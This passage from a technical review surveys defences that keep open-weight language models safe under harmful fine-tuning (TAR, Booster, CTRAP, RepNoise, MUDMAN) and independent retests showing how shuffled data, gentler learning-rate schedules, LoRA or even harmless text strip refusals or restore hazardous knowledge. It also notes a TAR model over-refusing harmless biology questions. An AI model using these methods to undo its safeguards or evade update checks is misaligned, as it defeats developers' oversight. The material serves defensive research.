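Cross-entropy has no upper limit, which could explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because Tamirisa and colleagues capped the cross-entropy in their comparison. If the outer loop averages ten steps, an uncapped loss of 100 at one step and 0 at the other nine counts the same as a loss of 10 at every step. Entropy can't exceed 11.76 at any step, so its average is high only if it is high at almost every step.

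Maximizing entropy may also remove more of the information an attacker can use. Cross-entropy is high whenever the model gives the right token a low probability, which can happen when the model is confidently and systematically wrong. Its predictions then still contain information about the right token, as they did for the classifier with swapped labels. At maximum entropy, the predictions are the same for every context, so they carry no information about the right token.

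Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B with a capped loss. After attack, this version answered 50.6% of the biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for TAR. Its general accuracy was lower than TAR's, at 49.1% compared with 54.7%.

### Results for hazardous knowledge

The main tests used questions from the WMDP benchmark, which covers expert knowledge closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons without asking about the most dangerous details. General accuracy was measured on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with the related subjects left out. There were 26 attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two fields. They differed in data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and lasted 500 steps by default.

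| Field | Undefended | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best other method after attack | General accuracy, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR's accuracy after attack stayed close to chance in all three fields, while the other four methods in the main comparison lost most of their protection. Biosecurity is the most informative field because the undefended model's accuracy was much higher there than in the other two.

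The loss of general accuracy is large, at 10.6 points on average, but a developer can recover some of it by accepting less resistance to attack. Reducing λ_TR from 4 to 1 in the biosecurity model raised general accuracy by 7.8 points, from 54.7% to 62.5%, while accuracy on the hazardous questions after attack rose by only 4.7 points, from 35.2% to 39.9%.

The protected model could still learn a harmless subject. After fine-tuning on economics texts, the biosecurity version improved from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, while its accuracy on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This is the study's most encouraging result for models that learn after release, because the update was much longer than a conversation and unrelated to the hazard, yet it left the safeguard largely intact.

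The averages probably make TAR look safer than it is. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and two of the 26 biosecurity attacks trained on ordinary text alone, which was unlikely to restore much hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues also added some attacks after finding that those attacks broke earlier versions of TAR, so the tests were not fully independent of the design.

### Why refusals held less well

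For refusals, TAR uses a different loss. The simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful answers for 64 steps. The outer loop then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trains the model to give a refusal a higher probability relative to a harmful answer to the same request. This version ran for 100 outer steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the model with five attacks that fine-tuned it on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. None of these conversations appeared in the simulations. They then measured how often a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) succeeded. MT-Bench grades the quality of ordinary conversation out of 10.

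| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Jailbreak success before attack | Average jailbreak success after attack | MT-Bench before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 14.7% | 72.5% | 8.1 |
| Representation Rerouting | 1.4% | 84.8% | 8.0 |
| TAR | 31.4% | 63.9% | 6.3 |

TAR reduced the jailbreak success rate after the attacks by 8.6 points, but jailbreaks still worked in almost two out of three cases (63.9%, although the paper's running text gives 61.7%). Before any fine-tuning, they worked more than twice as often on the TAR model as on the ordinary one. Representation Rerouting, a defence that pushes the activations for harmful inputs away from their original directions, had the best score before the attacks and the worst after them. This fits the earlier argument that a model's current answers are a poor guide to its answers after an update.

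By the end of training, the outer loop had met its objective, and the model ranked the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly every pair throughout the simulated attacks. However, the protection did not carry over to different harmful data or to jailbreak prompts. A low safety loss in simulation is therefore weak evidence of safe behaviour in use, even when the real update is also a fairly short fine-tuning run.

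Two differences could explain why removed knowledge held up better than refusals. To restore knowledge, an attacker has to teach the model many separate facts, and a few hundred training steps on one collection of text may not cover them. Undoing a refusal only requires changing which of two available answers the model prefers. The safeguard for knowledge can also scramble the model's processing of an entire subject, whereas a model that refuses harmful requests still has to understand them well enough to recognise them.

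The two experiments also differed in ways unrelated to knowledge or refusals. The knowledge version had more than seven times as many outer steps and gave tamper resistance a weight of 3 or 4 instead of 0.1. Its entropy loss keeps the attacker's loss high, which DPO does not necessarily do. The refusal model also went through 100 steps of ordinary fine-tuning after TAR to restore its usefulness, which may have removed some of the protection. So the gap between the two results doesn't establish that refusals are impossible to protect in this way.

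### Longer and unfamiliar attacks

The knowledge safeguard lasted well beyond the 64 steps that the outer loop simulated. Five runs of one attack used the same biosecurity data in different orders. In all five, the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau for 500 steps. Between 500 and 1,000 steps, the outcome depended on the order of the data.

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR that simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and each increase made the plateau higher and longer. At least within this range, a developer can therefore protect against longer attacks by using more computation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also scales up the simulated attacks.

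TAR withstood longer attacks better than unfamiliar kinds of attack. Every simulated attack updated all the model's weights with the same optimiser, at one of two learning rates. TAR was less reliable against parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA and against some learning rates that were not simulated.

Adding the missing attack to the simulations can close such a gap. An earlier version of TAR had not trained against attacks that combine ordinary and hazardous text in two stages, and these attacks raised its biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues included a 64-step version in the outer loop, 500-step versions reached only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They reasonably present this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses. It also means the original protection depended heavily on which attacks the outer loop simulated, and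 developers can patch only the weaknesses that someone has found.

### Simpler simulations

Later defences changed both the simulated attack and the result they train for. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe these look-ahead defences with one formula,

L_align(θ) + λR(θ′),

where L_align keeps the released model safe and useful, θ′ is the model after a simulated attack, and R penalises an unwanted result.

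*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) and *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulate a single step of harmful fine-tuning. *Antibody* (2026) does the same in its training before release. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal) generates the weight change directly.

| Method | Simulated change | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| MLAC | Several steps on a harmful task | A high loss on that task |
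| TAR | 64 steps of fine-tuning | Maximum entropy on hazardous text, or a preference for refusals |
| Booster | One harmful step of fixed length | Little reduction in the harmful loss |
| Antibody | One harmful step | A generic refusal |
| AntiDote | A generated LoRA patch | Safe answers despite the patch |
| CTRAP | One harmful step | A useless model |

Booster's setting is closer to a model that learns after release, because the attacker can't choose the update rule. A company fine-tunes its own model on data that customers upload, and some customers mix in harmful examples. Let f be the loss on refusals and h the loss on harmful answers. Booster minimises

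f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − αg)], with g = ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖.

The bracketed term is how much one harmful step of length α reduces the harmful loss. For a small step, it is approximately α‖∇h(w)‖, so training with Booster pushes the model towards weights where harmful examples produce only a small gradient.

Booster uses the first-order shortcut, which introduces very little error here. Its outer gradient for the bracket is ∇h(w) − ∇h(w − αg). For small α, this is about αH_h g, where H_h is the Hessian of h, and αH_h g is exactly the gradient of α‖∇h(w)‖. This agreement depends on the fixed step length and on using the same harmful batch in the inner step and the penalty, so it does not extend to the objective J.

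In the standard test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest came from a sentiment-classification task. They then gave the model 1,000 unseen harmful instructions. Booster reduced the share of unsafe answers from 33.7% to 8.3% and left accuracy on the sentiment task unchanged at about 93%. Averaged over fine-tuning datasets with 0% to 20% harmful data, the share fell from 33.6% to 10.9%. The extra training before release took about three times as long as ordinary safety training, but later fine-tuning needed no more computation than usual.

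The protection weakened as the attack grew. With 2,500 examples, 50.9% of the defended model's answers were unsafe, compared with 75.3% of the undefended model's. The protection also depended on the harmless examples in the upload. When these were general instructions instead of sentiment labels, Booster reduced unsafe answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%. In all of these tests, the harmful data came from the same distribution as in the simulations.

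The length of the simulated step needed careful tuning. Steps of 0.01 and 0.1 left 4.7% and 8.3% of answers unsafe, but a step of 0.5 left 72.4% unsafe, far more than with no defence. Booster needed surprisingly little harmful data. Fifty examples were enough for a good result, although twenty were not.

Antibody adds a second stage that runs during fine-tuning. Before release, Antibody looks for weights in a flat region of the harmful loss and trains the updated model to give a generic refusal. During fine-tuning on a customer's data, it gives more weight to examples that seem harmless than to those that seem harmful. Someone who has downloaded the model can skip the second stage, so Zloczower and colleagues leave it out of their analysis of open-weight models. A developer who controls how a deployed model learns could keep the second stage as a form of the input-dependent gate described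 earlier.

AntiDote replaces the simulated fine-tuning steps with a LoRA patch, which an adversary generates from the model's internal activations. It then trains the model to behave safely with the patch in place. This covers a type of change that TAR's simulations left out, and one patch can in principle represent a large change without running every step. AntiDote's usefulness for a model that learns by gradient steps depends on whether the generated patches resemble the changes that real data would cause.

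### Blocking harmful learning or ruining the model

Zloczower and colleagues divide defences by how they are meant to make the attacker fail. Anchoring keeps the model from learning the harmful behaviour. Self-destruction allows harmful learning but makes it destroy the model's general ability. MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody and AntiDote are anchoring methods, although the paper that introduced MLAC is titled "Self-Destructing Models". CTRAP is the look-ahead method that uses self-destruction.

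Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP because they doubted that a developer could remove only a model's harmful abilities. In their experiments on Llama-2-7B, two methods that tried to do this slowed harmful fine-tuning at first, but after about 400 steps the models had learned the harmful data about as well as an undefended model. They argue that a capable general learner can relearn whatever a defence removes, so a lasting defence has to remove the general ability too.

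CTRAP defines a collapse loss, which is low when the model predicts one fixed token e, such as the word "error", whatever the context:

ℓ_collapse(θ) = −E[(1/|y|) Σ_t log p(e | x, y_(<t); θ)].

Here x is a prompt from ordinary dialogue and y its answer. The outer loop minimises

ℓ_align(θ) + λℓ_collapse(θ − α∇ℓ_harmful(θ)).

The released model therefore behaves normally, but a harmful fine-tuning step moves it toward repeating the fixed token. In one published example, an attacked CTRAP model begins to answer a request and then writes "error" over and over.

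Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average across the models and across fully and partly harmful uploads, 4.0% of answers were unsafe with CTRAP, compared with 25.1% without a defence. After Gemma-2-9B was fine-tuned on 500 purely harmful examples, 11.3% of its answers were unsafe with CTRAP and 65.5% without a defence. In the purely harmful tests on that model, Booster was on average at most about two points better than no defence. Booster did much better with partly harmful data, and on Llama-2-7B it slightly outperformed CTRAP, with 3.1% of answers unsafe compared with 3.6%. Harmless fine-tuning didn't trigger the collapse, and average accuracy on three ordinary tasks stayed within a point of the undefended models' accuracy.

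A model trained with CTRAP can have a low share of unsafe answers because it produces meaningless words, which the measure counts as safe. That is reasonable when the only goal is to deny an attacker a useful model. TAR and CTRAP also differ less in practice than in design. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR kept hazardous knowledge low after an attack, the model's general accuracy was also low. They consider this acceptable because preserving the model is up to the attacker, but they warn that an honest user whose data contains some hazardous text could also end up with a poor model.

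That warning becomes a serious objection to self-destruction when a model learns after deployment, because a collapse would hurt its ordinary users. A historian might upload an archive of extremist pamphlets, or a moderator a file of abusive messages, and the model could become useless partway through the work. If updates persist, anyone who can feed the model harmful text could also disable it on purpose. The outer loop for such a model should therefore aim for anchoring.

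## How tamper-resistant models fared in independent tests

The designers of TAR, Booster and the other defences ran most of the tests described so far. When other researchers repeated or extended those tests, the defences usually did much worse. The protection that remained was mostly against attacks similar to those the designers had simulated.

### Repeating the original attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested TAR and Representation Noising (RepNoise), a defence by Domenic Rosati and colleagues that pushes a model's internal activations on harmful text toward random noise. They used the models that each defence's designers had released, checked their test methods with those designers, and mostly used the kinds of attack that the original papers claimed to resist. They tested only the version of TAR meant to suppress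 hazardous biology knowledge, because TAR's designers had reported only a marginal effect on refusals.

Rosati and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else, and ran each attack five times. The original results fell within the range of the new ones. But at two of the three learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

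An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so a defence has to withstand nearly every run. An attack that works three times in ten has an 83% chance of working at least once in five tries.

TAR also resisted attacks less well than first reported. Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks five times each, for 1,000 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the hazardous biology questions to about 45%. In the reruns, the highest accuracy across the five runs exceeded 60% for each attack, close to the undefended model's accuracy.

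Attacks also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the defences' own training code with a widely used trainer from Hugging Face. With that trainer, a model protected by RepNoise was about as vulnerable as one with no defence.

Independent evaluators also criticise the use of averages to report TAR's results. The version of the TAR paper they examined listed 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same fine-tuning data with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely broke the safeguard. Suppose the two LoRA attacks raise accuracy to 65% and the other 26 leave it at 30%. The average is 32.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but an attacker who chooses LoRA gets 65%.

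### How TAR stopped some attacks

When TAR stopped an attack, the attacker's loss jumped in the first few steps, when the gradients were extremely large. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients caused weight changes big enough to break the model. They tested this with a learning-rate schedule that started more gently. Most of the jump disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time.

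A model with one weight shows how a steep loss can stop an attack that uses a large step size but not one that uses a small step size. Let the attacker's loss be 15w², with w starting at 1. The gradient is 30w. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies w by −2, so the loss rises from 15 to 960 in three steps. With a step size of 0.01, each step multiplies w by 0.7, so the loss falls to about 1.8 in three steps.

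TAR's simulated attacks used only two learning rates, so the outer loop could satisfy its objective by accidentally finding weights that made those attacks unstable, even if the knowledge was still easy to recover. Tamirisa and colleagues had switched to an entropy loss to avoid a similar problem, but the new curves suggest that instability still provided part of the protection. A developer can check for this by repeating the simulated updates with smaller steps.

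### Whether the knowledge was gone

TAR's initial safeguard and RepNoise are both supposed to remove harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues argue that if the information were gone, training on unrelated data could not bring it back. But fine-tuning the TAR model on ordinary text, which its designers had used to preserve general knowledge, largely restored its accuracy on the hazardous questions.

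The finding that fine-tuning on economics texts left TAR's safeguard largely intact is therefore less reassuring. Both results can be correct, since the experiments used different texts and settings, but the economics result is not a good guide to harmless fine-tuning in general.

For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the harmful behaviour. One set of examples gave the assistant a new persona and tone, and the other came from earlier research into which harmless examples weaken safety. Neither set was typical, so a random sample of 100 might do less damage.

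The knowledge in the first released TAR model could be recovered without fine-tuning. Its accuracy was about chance on the standard test, which compares the scores the model gives to the letters A to D. But when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers, accuracy was above 45%. A second released version did not have this weakness, but it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found that TAR made the model answer some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused.

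### The narrower claim for TAR

The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and gives 500 as an example of a reasonable limit on the attacker. In the designers' five runs with reordered data, the outcomes diverged only after 500 steps, which supports the new figure.

This explains much of the disagreement, because the reruns shuffled the data and lasted 1,000 steps. It doesn't explain the success of the gentler learning-rate schedule, which removed most of the early jump in the loss. The 500-step claim therefore seems to hold for attacks like those in the five runs, but not for fine-tuning in general.

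A limited claim can still be useful. Qi and colleagues point to a rating for safes that certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They also say a defence that only makes harmless fine-tuning less likely to weaken safety would be real progress, as long as its designers claim no more than that.

### Twenty-one models under tuned attacks

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common benchmark because designers had tested their defences with different attacks and measures. It cites a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, which found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the best result at several hundred. The revised claim for TAR is consistent with the outside testers' figure.

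Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless text, and one manipulates the internal representation of the prompt without changing any weights. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings. The researchers kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer choices, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search would sometimes have picked models that complied with every request but had lost most of their ability.

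The tests measured harm with the StrongREJECT score, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without a special defence averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks. Smaller experiments with a 32-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

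Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the defences' designers. TAR's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any tampering, TAR scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model and about 0.10 for random guessing. Some of the drop came from formatting, because the TAR model gave no letter in 22% of its answers. When a language model graded the content of the answers instead, the score rose only to 0.24.

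A less capable model also gives worse answers to harmful requests, which lowers its StrongREJECT score without making it more likely to refuse. This happened with the smallest Qwen3 model, which scored lower after tampering than the largest one despite refusing about as often. After the malicious attacks, however, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Lost ability and preserved refusals probably both contributed to the TAR model's lower score.

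How strong TAR looks depends on the grader. GPT-4o-mini assigned the scores above using a written rubric. Hossain and colleagues repeated the grading with a small model trained to reproduce the rubric's scores. With this second grader, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. TAR therefore makes successful attacks harder to find, though the worst case is still bad.

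### Harmless fine-tuning in the benchmark

For the two harmless tests, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,350 passages from BookCorpus, none of them harmful. This still made the models more harmful, and they lost little ability. The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a StrongREJECT score of 0.35 on these two tests, far below its 0.85 on the malicious ones.

The defence CRL helped only in the tests with harmless fine-tuning. It trains a model to group its internal representations of harmful prompts together, so that it can't produce detailed answers to them. CRL lowered the average after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious fine-tuning stayed at 0.85. Two of CRL's designers also co-wrote the benchmark, so this result is not fully independent.

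The harmless results are probably on the high side because they also come from the most harmful settings found in the search. A developer who chose the settings for another purpose would probably do less damage.

### Retraining the defences

Because a released model shows how a defence worked on only one model, Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences more widely by applying them to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B themselves. TAR lowered the malicious average on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. Booster and three other defences stayed within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The remaining two defences badly damaged the Llama models, reducing their MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, but the models' malicious averages were still at least 0.70.

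These results may understate what the methods can do, because Hossain and colleagues mostly used the default settings from the original papers. TAR helped only one of the three models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its designers had used to develop it. The weak effect on that model doesn't seem to come from a faulty reimplementation. When Hossain and colleagues ran five attacks from the TAR paper on their own version, the average score was 0.717, compared with 0.760 without the defence, and the original results for refusals were also modest.

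### A weaker attack

Several of the defences were designed for milder attacks than those in the benchmark, so Hossain and colleagues added a weaker LoRA attack with 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. At the benchmark's usual batch size of 16, that is at most 1,024 examples, about 20 of them harmful.

The researchers first searched for the settings that made a weak attack most effective on each undefended model. They then tuned the defence's settings to resist that attack. Finally, they searched for the best weak and full-strength attacks on the tuned model. This last search let the attacker adapt to the defence, so the defence could not succeed just by resisting one set of attack settings.

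They tuned Booster and TAR-V, a variant of TAR that simulates one attack step instead of 64. The table shows the three results they highlight from the six combinations of defence and model.

| Defence | Model | StrongREJECT score after the weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3-8B | 0.56 → 0.07 |
| Booster | Llama-3-8B | 0.56 → 0.41 |
| TAR-V | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 → 0.22 |

The starting scores may be for defences with default settings rather than undefended models, since Hossain and colleagues present the drops as gains from tuning. Either way, a final score of 0.07 is very low. The other three combinations probably improved less.

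This is the best independent evidence that simulating updates can protect refusals. Both defences simulate one harmful training step, and the tuned versions kept some of their protection in runs of up to 64 steps. But even with tuned settings, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.08, or roughly a sixth.

The protection didn't extend to the full-strength LoRA attack. Every model scored at least 0.82 after that attack, whether or not its defence had been tuned. The full-strength attack differed from the weak one in both how long it could run and its share of harmful data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. In Booster's original tests, its protection weakened as the attack grew, which suggests that the amount of harmful data matters a great deal.

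The weak attack matters more to a developer whose model learns mainly from harmless documents than to someone who releases weights to the public. The Qwen3-8B result is promising for that developer, but the much smaller gain on Llama-3-8B suggests that the method needs testing on each model.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested the simplest way to get past a defence, which is to keep training. They applied six defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps. They did this at three learning rates, giving 72 runs on defended models, and attacked the undefended models in the same way for comparison. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness with the StrongREJECT score and general ability with 600 questions from four standard tests.

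The six defences included Booster and CTRAP but not TAR. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, just below the undefended model's 0.528. These scores come from a fine-tuned grader, so they can't be compared directly with the benchmark's rubric scores.

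The count of 72 out of 72 is less informative than it sounds because even a tiny rise counts as erosion. Individual runs differ a lot, as the table shows for the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | peak of 0.363, end at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
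| VAA on Zephyr-7B | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

Vaccine trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations, and VAA does so while disturbing its weights. The attack on the Vaccine model left it more harmful and more capable than when it was released. CTRAP is supposed to make the model collapse under harmful fine-tuning, but Zephyr with CTRAP lost only 0.073 of its general ability while becoming very harmful.

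VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception, with low harmfulness at all three learning rates. But the defense lowered the model's starting general ability from 0.664 to 0.425. On Qwen3-8B, VAA limited the harm partly because the model lost ability, and its final ability score of 0.255 would be close to guessing on questions with four options.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once. Repeated tests of RepNoise and TAR showed that the order of the data alone can change the result, so small differences between the defences mean little. The overall pattern is more reliable because it appears across four models and several kinds of defence. They also used only one harmful dataset. They chose the settings for four defences by testing them, but for Booster and CTRAP they used the final version from training.

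Their curves are less informative about short updates because the learning rate rose gradually over the first 337 steps, which made the early part of the attack unusually weak. A 64-step attack with its own learning-rate schedule could do more damage than the curves show at step 64.

### A limited picture of the attacker

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and attribute the erosion to the narrow assumptions about the attacker that each builds into its training loss. Look-ahead defences such as TAR, Booster and CTRAP, one of four groups in the survey, assume that the real attack will resemble the one simulated during training.

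| What the loss trains for | What it assumes about the attack | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety after small changes to the weights or activations | The changes stay small | Vaccine, VAA |
| Removal of harmful information | The attacker can't rebuild the missing features | RepNoise |
| A link between harmful learning and lost ability | The link survives further training | SDD, SEAM |

The assumption is easiest to see in a defence against small changes. Its loss has the form

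max_(δ∈Δ) L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ),

where Δ is a limited set of changes, L_align measures safety and usefulness, and L_c measures general ability. The defence looks for weights θ that stay safe under the worst change in Δ. Suppose Δ contains every change to the weights of length up to 0.5, and an attacker takes steps of length 0.01 in a constant direction. After 50 steps the model reaches the edge of Δ, and the loss has trained nothing beyond it.

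A look-ahead defence is similarly limited by the length and type of attack it simulates, as the three-number model showed. The designer can simulate more steps but has to stop before release, while the attacker decides how long to train afterward. Once the attacker has the weights, the defence cannot prevent further updates or return the model to the region it protects.

This is a convincing explanation of why a defence might fail, but it doesn't predict when it will. TAR and MLAC both withstood some attacks for many more steps than they had simulated. Zloczower and colleagues did not measure when each model left its protected region, and they describe their picture of the loss as only one possible mechanism. VAA's result on Zephyr could be a counterexample, or 3,375 steps could have been too few.

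The argument about enforcement applies when an attacker controls the weights. A developer who runs the updates can enforce the limits the defence assumes, for example by resetting the weights before the model takes more steps than the outer loop simulated.

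## Whether safety survives ordinary, non-hostile updates

A developer who runs the inner loop can do things that the designers of tamper-resistant models could not. Most users of such a model also want it to learn something useful, and few are trying to remove its refusals. The table compares the two settings.

| | Attacker with the released weights | Developer running the inner loop |
|---|---|---|
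| Data | The attacker picks it, and it is usually harmful | Users supply it, and the developer can filter it |
| Inner loss | The attacker picks it | The developer fixes it before release |
| Step size | The attacker can try many and keep the one that works | The developer fixes it before release |
| Number of steps | The attacker stops when the attack succeeds | It depends on the length of the text, up to a limit the developer sets |
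| Reset of the weights | The attacker keeps the changed weights | The developer decides, and the standard practice in test-time training is to restore the original weights after each answer |

The developer also chooses which weights can change, and can test the model between updates and undo a bad one.

### How much tamper resistance carries over

In their benchmark, Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings that made each attack most harmful. A developer could instead use the same search to find and release the combination that learns well and weakens refusals least. A defence that fails against an attacker with full control may therefore still be good enough for one fixed update rule with a limited number of steps. But harmless fine-tuning also made models more harmful in that benchmark, so the failures are still a reason for concern about ordinary updates.

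The successes of TAR and Booster are just as hard to transfer to a model that learns after deployment. Both methods train a model to resist harmful fine-tuning, but a model that learns in use needs to learn from useful updates and still refuse harmful requests afterward. Neither method's outer loop measures safety after a useful update.

One reason to still expect some protection is that Booster keeps the gradient of h, the model's loss on harmful answers, small at the released weights. To first order, a step on a harmless document u can change h by at most η‖∇h‖‖∇ℓ_u‖, so a single step from those weights can't change h much, whatever the document.

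But the weights move away from that point as the model learns. Suppose ‖∇h‖ is 0.1, the document's gradient has length 1, and the step size is 0.01. A hundred steps in the same direction move the weights a distance of 1, and the bound allows h to change by only 0.1. But if h curves downward along that direction with a second derivative of −2, the curvature lowers h by another 1, ten times as much. Booster's penalty tests the curvature only along the harmful gradient, so learning something useful could still lower h this way if it moves the weights in some other direction.

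### Updates on the prompt alone

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, by Simone Antonelli, Sadegh Akhondzadeh and Aleksandar Bojchevski, provides the most direct evidence on test-time training. When seven open models adapted to a prompt with no added harmful data, the average share of prompts that drew a harmful answer at least once in ten tries rose from 4% to 17%. The two largest models barely changed.

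The prompts were themselves harmful requests, so this is not quite a test of ordinary use. A model that reads a company's annual report before receiving such a request has trained on very different text. The average also seems to use the most damaging number of steps for each model. In several models, the rate returned to its starting level or fell below it after further steps. The refusals may have recovered, or the models may have become less coherent, since the graders counted incoherent answers as safe. Each of the 50 prompts is worth two percentage points, so the test can't detect a small change in the largest models.

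Neither model tested gave harmful answers after prompt-only updates through a commercial fine-tuning service, although Antonelli and colleagues did not tune the settings for that service. Updates on user-supplied harmful material did far more damage than prompt-only updates.

They also tried a safeguard that only the developer running the updates can use. The developer keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening words of a harmful answer, and measures the model's perplexity on those words before and after each update. If the perplexity falls by more than a threshold, the developer flags the update. In tests on four models with five-step updates, this check flagged every update on harmful examples and at most 2% of updates on ordinary instructions or maths problems.

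Harmless updates rarely raised the likelihood of harmful answers as much as harmful updates did, which is mildly reassuring. However, the check would miss a smaller weakening of safety, and Antonelli and colleagues expect that an attacker who learned or guessed its private questions could evade it.

They want safety evaluations to test models while their weights are changing. They also conclude that developers need alignment methods that explicitly account for weight updates during use, including methods that keep a model from drifting toward harmful behaviour. An outer loop with a safety term would be one such method. The check already measures how an update changes the model's readiness to give harmful answers, which is close to what that term would train.

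### Unlearning that resists relearning

Unlearning is training that tries to remove a skill or body of knowledge from a model. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated inner loop to make the removal last. The method regularly copies the model and trains the copy on the material to be forgotten. It then computes the unlearning gradient at the copy's weights and applies that gradient to the original model, which is a form of the first-order approximation.

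They hypothesize that the copy helps because ordinary unlearning may leave the relevant parts of the network inactive, and a gradient can't erase inactive parts. Training the copy would activate those parts so that the gradient can act on them.

The main novelty is a mask. Let g_i be the unlearning gradient for weight i and r_i a running average of the gradient on text the model should still handle well. The method changes the weight only if g_i and r_i have the same sign. A step then changes the loss on ordinary text by about

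−η Σ g_i r_i,

with the sum running over the weights that change. Every product in the sum is positive, so to first order the update can't make the model worse at ordinary text.

Sondej and colleagues tested three models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters. In one set of experiments they removed the ability to write Python, which is harmless but easy to measure, and in another, hazardous biology knowledge. After each removal, they retrained the model on the same subject. They report that MUDMAN outperformed TAR by 40%. However, they had adapted TAR to their setup and left out its initial safeguard, which mattered a great deal in TAR's own tests. Most of the improvement came from the mask. Simulated relearning clearly helped in the biology experiment but not in all the others.

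The biology experiment excluded any run that lowered the model's MMLU score by more than one percentage point, a much smaller drop than the 10.6 points lost with TAR. But an automated search chose each method's settings by measuring its resistance to the same kind of retraining used for the reported results. The comparison between methods is fair, but each method probably looks more resistant than it would against a retraining procedure that the search had not used.

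For a model that learns in use, the more important limitation of the MUDMAN experiments is that every retraining run was on the removed subject. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary text could bring back knowledge that TAR had suppressed. MUDMAN has not been tested this way. Sondej and colleagues suggest a related test, in which the model is retrained on one set of facts and tested on others.

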